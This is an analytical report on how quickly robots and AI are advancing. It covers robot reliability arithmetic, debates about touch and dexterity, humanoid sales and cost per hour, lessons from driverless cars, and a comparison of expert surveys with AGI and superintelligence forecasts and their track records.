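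Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller that can already handle walking or grasping. A test on real hardware was more encouraging. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. When the model chose movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could choose only from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on an easier test. The menu seems to have caused the low score, because the same model did well when it could adjust its movements to what it saw.

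Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks. On the five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

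Playground calculates that if the recent pace continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. The projection rests on only three months of results, and two new models account for much of the gain. Still, the results suggest that progress in language models has some bearing on physical skill.

### Why 96% may not be enough

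Small error rates matter even more in physical work than on a computer, because a robot can't restore the world to an earlier version. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure spoils the result:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The robot completes the task 82% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, it would have to succeed at about 99.7% of the steps.

If Apollo's 96% success rate applies to each bracket, it would fail about 20 times in a shift of 500 brackets. A worker who needed two minutes to fix each failure would lose 40 minutes, and would have to stay close enough to notice them. That might be acceptable if one person could watch ten robots, but much less so if a missing bracket stopped the line.

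A second attempt helps a great deal when it is possible. If the robot noticed every failure and could try once more with the same chance of success, it would fail on fewer than one bracket in 500. But if half the failures left a bracket on the floor or jammed in the wrong slot, at least ten in 500 would still need a person. Some failures, such as dropping a wine glass, rule out a second attempt entirely.

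Training on a robot's own mistakes can reduce its error rate, but it may take several rounds. Going from 4% failures to 0.1% takes more than five halvings, and later ones may be harder because the remaining failures come from situations the robot rarely meets. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, considers it practically certain that humanoids at work will meet situations their training didn't cover, such as a precariously placed set of china. He adds that humanoids are lighter and slower than cars, so their mistakes should usually do less harm. But a humanoid that loses its balance can still fall on someone.

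Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of testing for one task in one setting.

### Can robots learn skilled hands without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that most developers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises the plan to teach robots mainly with videos of people using their hands. Such videos show where the fingers go but not what they feel or how hard they press.

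A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them more than they realise. Brooks describes an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person took a match from a box and lit it. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbled and took about four times as long, despite seeing the match clearly.

Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had already spent decades working out how to record them. Nobody has an equally good way to record touch. Asterisk's Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's conversation, takes him to mean that the sensors needed to record it don't really exist yet.

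Developers reply by demonstrating tasks that seem to need touch. Physical Intelligence's robots can put a key in a lock and spread peanut butter without force sensors. The roboticist who spoke to Scientific American had expected both tasks to require them, and said he had "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators." A camera can show indirectly how hard a robot is pressing, because bread bends under a knife and a key stops moving when it hits the edge of the lock. Robots can also have senses that people lack. Collier mentions infrared as a possible supplement to pressure sensors, just as some driverless cars use lidar to make up for cameras' limits.

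These demonstrations refute the claim that a robot must feel a key to insert it. They don't refute Brooks's main argument, which was about robots with human-like hands that learn from videos of people. The robots in the demonstrations had simple grippers and learned from people operating them by remote control. Recordings of those sessions include the robot's own movements, which a video of a person lacks.

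Google's results with human-like hands give Brooks some support. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July an Apollo robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but screwed one in only 36% of the time and sealed a zip-lock bag 40% of the time. People feel the threads catch when they screw in a bulb and the edges click together when they seal a bag. But both tasks demand very precise alignment, so either poor control or a lack of touch could explain the failures.

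Tasks in which the robot can't see its fingers would be a better test. A plumber reaches behind a sink and finds a nut by feel, and a nurse feels for a vein under the skin. If robots without touch sensors learned to do such tasks reliably, Brooks would be wrong about how much touch matters. If they improved only at tasks in full view of a camera, he would look right, and developers would have to build better sensors and collect touch data, of which little exists.

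Neither side has shown that skilled robot hands are impossible. Brooks objects to current methods. Google DeepMind acknowledges that using several fingers to handle objects remains challenging, according to Humanoid Guide.

### Poor control or poor bodies?

When a humanoid fails to fold a shirt, its control system may have chosen the wrong movements, or its hands may be unable to make the right ones. In the Asterisk conversation, Ajeya Cotra of METR leans towards control as the bigger problem. Lee thinks robot bodies are also far from good enough.

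Remote control can help show whether a robot's body or its control system is holding it back. If a robot can't fold a shirt on its own but a skilled operator can fold one through it, the body is good enough for that task and the control system is at fault. The body is also good enough for any task the robot learns from remote-control demonstrations, because an operator has already done that task through it. An operator's failure is weaker evidence that the body is inadequate, because an operator who can't feel what the robot touches may fail at something that better control could achieve.

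Several results support Cotra's view. Gemini Robotics 2.5 went from never closing a toolbox lid to closing it 93% of the time, and the gain seems to come from a change of model rather than a new kind of arm. In RoboColiseum, one model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly and couldn't lift it. After the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, which showed that its simulated body was already capable of the task.

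Better hardware can make control harder. The hand on Apollo 2 can move in 22 independent ways, while a simple gripper mostly opens and closes. Humanoid Guide reports stronger results for Google's grippers than for its robot hands, although the tasks weren't identical. A robot may need much better control before it benefits from a more capable hand.

But better control won't stop a motor from wearing out. Lee contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repairs after a few days with a human body that can work for decades. Skin heals after a cut, but nobody knows how to manufacture a steel or plastic finger that does. He compares the problem to flight, where aircraft outperform birds in many ways but engineers still can't build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

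Short demonstrations can't show how serious this is. Thirteen hours of making espresso tests endurance better than a two-minute video, but it is less than two ordinary working days. Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving, and to know whether a great hand is beyond current engineering or just unprofitable to develop. An AI company could easily afford one if it cost $100 million.

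Lee has doubts about current robot bodies, but he thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

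## How soon robots could change work

Robots that do one useful job cheaply and reliably can change how people work if manufacturers build enough of them, even if the robots lack human-like hands and superhuman intelligence. Robots that weld cars or carry shelves already meet that standard, so their effect on work could keep growing even if AI stopped improving.

### Robots in use today

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that stay in one place.

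Humanoids are a tiny part of the market. In its first count, IFR put 2025 sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). Part of the gap arises because IFR counts only machines taller than 140 centimetres, which leaves out one of the best-selling models, the Unitree G1, at about 130 centimetres.

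| Kind of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Household, such as robot vacuum cleaners | Almost 34.2 million |
| Industrial | More than 600,000 |
| Transport and logistics, including warehouses | 117,500 |
| Humanoid | About 7,000 to more than 13,000 |

The household and logistics figures come from an IFR release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). They cover only the 238 suppliers in IFR's sample, so the true totals are probably higher. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses.

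Humanoid sales are growing much faster than sales of other robots, but the exact rate is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

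### What people buy humanoids for

More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 19% guided or served visitors. Manufacturing used 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. IFR's forecast for 2026 implies that factories installed roughly 80 times as many ordinary industrial robots over the same six months.

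Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Makers earn money by selling humanoids that produce training data, but the buyers are betting that later robots will be useful. If those later robots aren't useful, that part of the demand could disappear.

Data from another firm, Smart Analytics Global, look more favourable, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of first-half shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. "Commercial" might include greeting customers in a shop, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference from Counterpoint's figures. Eastmoney attributes most of the third-quarter increase to parks, shops and other public places, so the latest growth doesn't suggest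 a rush into factories.

### Announced, shipped and working

Tesla shows that a company's targets for robots can be far ahead of its working robots. The company began building its Optimus humanoid on production lines in California in October 2026. Elon Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026). That is about a million a year, more than all the industrial robots factories installed in 2025.

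Tesla's quarterly update gave no production target for its Optimus robot, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) points out. Musk now expects the first customer deliveries in late 2027 and blames the delay on problems with hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Fred Lambert, 2026). In 2025 Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids at most.

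Chinese companies have got further with production. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). This is strong evidence that a company can make humanoids in quantity, but it doesn't show how many are doing jobs that people would otherwise be paid to do.

Carmakers are among the keenest early customers for humanoids, and Bieller says they have single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of them in their plants. IFR finds that humanoids often still need an operator to control them remotely. The industry doesn't publish the most useful figure, which would be the number of hours that humanoids work for paying customers without a remote operator.

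### The cost of a robot hour

If a humanoid costs $50,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years, its purchase price comes to about $4.20 per hour of use. If it works at half human speed, the purchase price comes to about $8.30 for the work a person does in an hour.

These inputs are only illustrative, but AgiBot's sales provide some evidence on price. The company took in nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, or about $31,000 of revenue per robot. The average price may be lower, since the revenue could include other products. At $31,000, the purchase cost falls to about $2.60 an hour.

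In *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger projects that an advanced humanoid will sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 and cost about $2 an hour to operate. If a $25,000 robot worked for the same 12,000 hours, its purchase price alone would come to $2.08 an hour. The projection therefore leaves almost nothing for repairs or supervision unless robots last longer or work more hours than this.

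A fuller calculation includes those costs:

cost of an hour's human work = (price / lifetime hours + power + repairs + supervision) / speed

Speed is 1 for a robot as fast as a person. Take the $50,000 robot at half speed, and add 10 cents an hour for power, $2.50 for repairs and one supervisor, paid $30 an hour, for every ten robots. The repair and supervision figures are guesses. The total is $19.50, and changing one input at a time gives:

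| Change | Cost of an hour's human work |
|---|---|
| None | $19.50 |
| Price falls to $31,000 | $16.40 |
| Robot lasts six years | $15.40 |
| One supervisor for 100 robots | $14.10 |
| Robot works at full human speed | $9.80 |
| Robot works only 1,000 hours a year | $44.50 |
| Each robot needs its own operator | $73.50 |

In this example, supervision affects the cost most. Robots become cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker only when one person can look after at least four of them. A lower robot price can't make up for a full-time operator at that wage. An operator in another country who earned $3 an hour would bring the cost back to $19.50, but that would move the job abroad instead of automating it.

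Reliability affects a robot's cost more than its purchase price does, because a robot that often fails needs repairs and someone nearby. Roland Berger estimates that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use, and that current humanoids run for two to eight hours on a charge.

Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the industrial robots installed worldwide each year at $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, they cost about $31,000 each on average, close to AgiBot's revenue per humanoid. An industrial arm is usually faster than a humanoid and can last more than ten years, though fitting it into a production line can cost as much as the arm itself.

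In the conversation with Cotra, Lee says that a robot simpler than a humanoid can already do 90% of many jobs if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A humanoid would have to cost less than that person's help, which may take only a few minutes an hour.

### Thirteen doublings

Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million means multiplying their number by 10,000, which takes about thirteen doublings:

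log₂(100,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 13.3

How soon the number of humanoid robots could grow from 10,000 to 100 million depends on how long each doubling takes. The number of industrial robots took almost seven years to double, and at that pace the thirteen doublings needed would take about 90 years. Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to roughly triple in 2026, to more than 50,000. If the number of humanoids tripled every year, it would reach 100 million in a little over eight years.

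Forecasters expect slower growth than that. IDC (2026), a market research firm, predicts more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and Bank of America predicts 1.2 million. Both forecasts imply that shipments will nearly double each year. If shipments kept growing at the same rate after 2030, manufacturers would have built 100 million humanoids in total by about 2036 to 2038.

Many of the early robots would have worn out by then. If robots last three years, keeping 100 million at work means building about 33 million replacements a year. Lee expects the whole process to take 10 to 20 years once someone has a prototype with all the physical abilities employers need. Cotra would extrapolate from production figures if they were doubling steadily, as people do with solar panels. The two disagree mainly about whether today's humanoids are good enough for the 10 to 20 years to have started.

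Raw materials are unlikely to be the first limit on robot production. Carmakers build about 90 million vehicles a year, and a car weighs as much as 20 humanoid robots, so a twentieth of the car industry's materials could supply some 90 million robots. Precision parts are harder to get. An advanced humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, the motor and gear units that move its joints, so a hundred million robots would need around 3 billion actuators.

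Roland Berger reports that makers of precision gears and strong motors operate on a small scale and take a long time to deliver, even for pilot programmes. The cost of actuators has to fall by 50% to 90%. Suppliers hesitate to build factories before they know which design will become standard, and the consultancy doesn't expect designs to settle until 2028 or 2029. Trade restrictions may also force Western companies to pay two to three times as much for some critical parts.

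These are ordinary industrial problems, and phone and electric car makers have solved similar ones. But each solution takes time, and a shortage of one part can delay production of the whole robot.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of any robot that works among the public. In 1995, a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip of about 2,800 miles across the United States, while people worked the pedals. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and gave its first driverless ride on public roads in 2015. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip.

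Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This is Waymo's own analysis, but a difference this large over so many miles is unlikely to be luck. The service is still small compared with Uber, which handled more than 200 million trips a week in 2024, including deliveries.

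On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but kept its city service running. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

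A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers on average and still behave badly in situations that any of them would understand. Because Waymo's cars share software, a fault in one can affect them all, and a regulator or the company may stop the whole fleet at once. An employer that replaced its warehouse staff with copies of one robot would face the same risk. A software repair can also reach every copy, which is impossible with human drivers.

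General-purpose robots will probably also be slow to go from good to reliable. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take. Working technology doesn't guarantee fast growth either. Six years ago he reported on Starship, whose small delivery robots drive along pavements at four miles an hour, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

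General-purpose robots look harder than self-driving cars in other ways. Waymo could start with cars that manufacturers already knew how to build and maintain, while the makers of household robots are still working on the body. A household robot also has to touch things all day, which a car mostly has to avoid.

But a robot that drops a box in a fenced-off warehouse does far less harm than a car that misjudges a junction, so employers can start using robots earlier, at slower speeds and on the easiest tasks. Robot developers also have far better AI than Google had in 2009. The 25-year wait for driverless taxis therefore shows how long the last few per cent of reliability can take, but it is a poor guide to when employers could start using robots that are useful without it.

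### Disruption, bottleneck or explosion

People who agree about what today's robots can do still expect very different things from them.

RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological disruption, thinks robots will transform work without AGI. In *Myth* (2026), it argues that employers need machines that can do particular tasks, such as stocking a shelf or picking fruit, and that human operators can make up for a robot's limited intelligence during the early years. It expects machines to be able to do almost all work by the 2040s.

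The point about tasks is sound, and the existence of 5 million industrial robots supports it. RethinkX's examples of superhuman narrow systems, such as chess programs and AlphaFold, are weaker evidence because none of them has to handle objects. The number of humanoids also limits how soon they could disrupt work. Bank of America forecasts that companies will have built roughly 2.5 million by the end of 2030, less than one for every thousand workers in the world. Before then, large job losses are more likely to come from specialised machines in a few places, such as warehouses, than from humanoids.

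The programmer George Hotz thinks the physical world holds AI back. His company, comma, makes driver-assistance devices, and in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) he complains of suppliers that send the wrong part and components that fail after 20 minutes. Shipping from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, regardless of how intelligent the customer is. On this view, AI could become brilliant and still change the physical economy slowly.

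Lee adds that much industrial knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI companies will have good reason to train systems on that knowledge, and that more capable AI could learn the missing parts by trial and error.

The third view is that superintelligent AI would remove these obstacles itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) as a process with three stages:

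1. **AI directs people.** Workers follow instructions from AI that knows more than any manager or engineer. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. **Robots build robots.** Once robots can do all the physical work, they can build more robots and the factories that make them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology, the whole system could double about once a year.
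3. **Very small machines build more of themselves.** These could eventually double in days or weeks, as some living things do.

The second stage depends on how quickly a robot can repay its own cost. If a robot and its share of the factories, mines and power stations take $60,000 worth of work to build, and the robot does $30,000 worth of work a year, it can replace itself in two years. That time shrinks as better designs reduce the work needed to build them and faster robots do more work each year.

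Production has doubled yearly before. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. Hotz's examples don't rule out this pace, because a three-week voyage and the three months needed to make a chip both fit within a year. A stronger objection is that new mines often take more than ten years to open. Wartime manufacturers could also convert existing car factories and needed only four doublings, whereas robot makers starting from 10,000 would need about thirteen to reach 100 million.

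The first stage could matter more than the others in the early years because it needs no new robots. Cotra and Lee discuss a version in which people wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes people would refuse to work this way.

Hotz's view and the third view differ over AI that doesn't exist yet, so today's sales figures can't show which is right. A factory that used AI to halve the time from a new robot design to mass production would support the idea of an industrial explosion. If AI designed much better robots but suppliers still took years to deliver the parts, that would support Hotz's view.

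### Predictions for 2027

Some predictions about robots can be tested within about a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil is skeptical of sudden change, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, after which robots might improve much faster than current sales trends suggest.

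Robots aren't far from Erdil's mark on easy laundry. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a claim by the robotics company Figure that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they folded towels, made beds and tidied living rooms. A similar model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Shirts and trousers are harder to fold than towels, and the success rate doesn't show how long the robots took.

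A fair test would time a robot against an ordinary adult at folding a mixed basket of unfamiliar clothes, in a home new to the robot and with no remote operator. In the cost example above, going from half speed to full speed cuts the price of an hour's work from $19.50 to $9.80. That saving would disappear if someone had to stand by and refold a third of the shirts.

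## What forecasters and experts expect

Many published forecasts of "human-level AI" differ because they predict different events. For example, Kokotajlo gave 2027 as the date for superintelligence, while Erdil gave 2040 for the automation of all work.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the largest survey of its kind. In October 2023 they contacted people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15%. They asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

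| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task could also do every occupation. Yet researchers' answers put the full automation of occupations 69 years after machines outperform people at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but both questions told researchers to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. A likelier reason is that the researchers asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem more distant.

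Neither date is precise, since a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years. The change between surveys is more informative. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, yet the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier in one year. People still quote 2047 as the latest expert view, though the researchers answered before the first reasoning models existed.

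The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in March 2025 of 475 respondents, most of them academics. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their doubt about this method gives little evidence of when they expect AGI, because a researcher who expected a new way of learning to produce it by 2030 could have given the same answer as one who expected no AGI this century.

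### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys the same group every month or so. This group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). It also includes members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The institute chose the experts, so they aren't a random sample, but asking them repeatedly shows when they change their minds.

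The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

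This bar is much higher than the median human level that Genewein and colleagues use for AGI. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. When asked to assume that this would happen and say when, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

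The institute summarises this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, which makes AGI sound likelier than the experts think it is. Their date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century:

chance of AGI by 2050 ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

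The panel's short-term forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

Such surveys are easy to misunderstand, as an earlier question shows. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. It then reported the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario differs from the probability of that scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 25% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording but maintained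 that the mistake didn't affect its main findings.

The institute also worked with METR on *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study on whether AI progress would suddenly speed up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled. This estimate covers only one company and falls short of the threefold increase that forecasters were asked about, but it makes 8% look low.

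### Forecasts from November 2026

The shortest forecasts now come from people who follow AI research closely. Patel published his own forecast and interviewed Erdil and Kokotajlo together. He interviewed Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, separately in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo.

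| Forecaster | Event | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government, if AI companies don't slow down | About one in three within a year |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than the top experts at virtually all tasks, without a deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
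| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how far AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. Patel reports that they don't consider the gap between 20% and 50% very large, because either number would justify serious preparation. Erdil's two forecasts are consistent, because full automation presumably includes physical work, and it could come through years of steady progress without any explosion.

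Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by late 2027 assumes that developers don't take precautions that slow them down considerably. He thinks the chance is much lower if they do, so superintelligence could fail to appear by then without proving him wrong.

The AI Futures Project also expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, defined as the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, such as extending trends in research taste and in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the methods draw on overlapping evidence from a few companies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

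In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR's report is about automating AI research and provides no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that excels in every field. People who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt that step. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up partly because it had more chips for experiments. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but grew less comfortable with that position.

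Predictions on public forecasting websites fall between these forecasts and the expert panel's. On 4 September, the median date for AGI on one such site, Metaculus, was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Metaculus has more than one question about AGI, and the date depends on how each defines it. The strictest requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car, so poor robot dexterity could delay AGI by that definition for years.

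### How quickly the dates move

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for a related milestone, AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed. Less than three months later, METR's report led all the project's forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

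Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks several people's published dates for AGI. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, but only one did in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The evidence changed a great deal in 2026, so forecasters had reason to revise their dates. But swings of several years within months suggest that each new date is very uncertain. For example, even the most aggressive version of the August model assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report. Either something improbable happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters mostly concluded that the model was wrong and moved their dates accordingly, though METR itself considers a wide range of estimates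 plausible.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to Williams, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI earned one that July. This single miss could be bad luck, since events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries.

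But later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions, including his own, with results. He says his were more optimistic than most.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics? | About 2054 (over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
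| What will the best FrontierMath score be at the end of 2026? | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| What will the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, be at the end of 2026? | 23% (Todd, August 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| What will OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue be at the end of 2026? | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

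The institute's own experts did a little better on mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

Predictions of a plateau have been less accurate. The psychologist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and progress has not stalled since. Part of his argument has held up, because he wanted to combine neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules, and today's models do use code and proof checkers. In July 2025, Marcus called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

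*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. This also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that AI could meaningfully outdo people at geopolitical forecasting. Alexander adds that researchers do not yet know how much of this skill carries over to less conventional questions. The same uncertainty applies to human superforecasters, who earned their reputation largely on questions about politics and world events.

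### Forecasts that were too fast

Optimists have a longer record of wrong predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis to be on the road the next year.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted only one as a success, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. The failures were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three predictions for the end of 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would join the workforce as agents, and that it would be smarter than any human.

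Todd judges the heads of AI companies much less harshly. He thinks that anyone who assumed their six-month forecasts would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger scores predictions by whether they came true by their deadlines, while Todd considers how late they were. A prediction for 2025 that comes true in 2026 is useless for planning next year's budget, but it is fairly good evidence about where the technology is heading. Simon does badly by either measure because he was off by decades.

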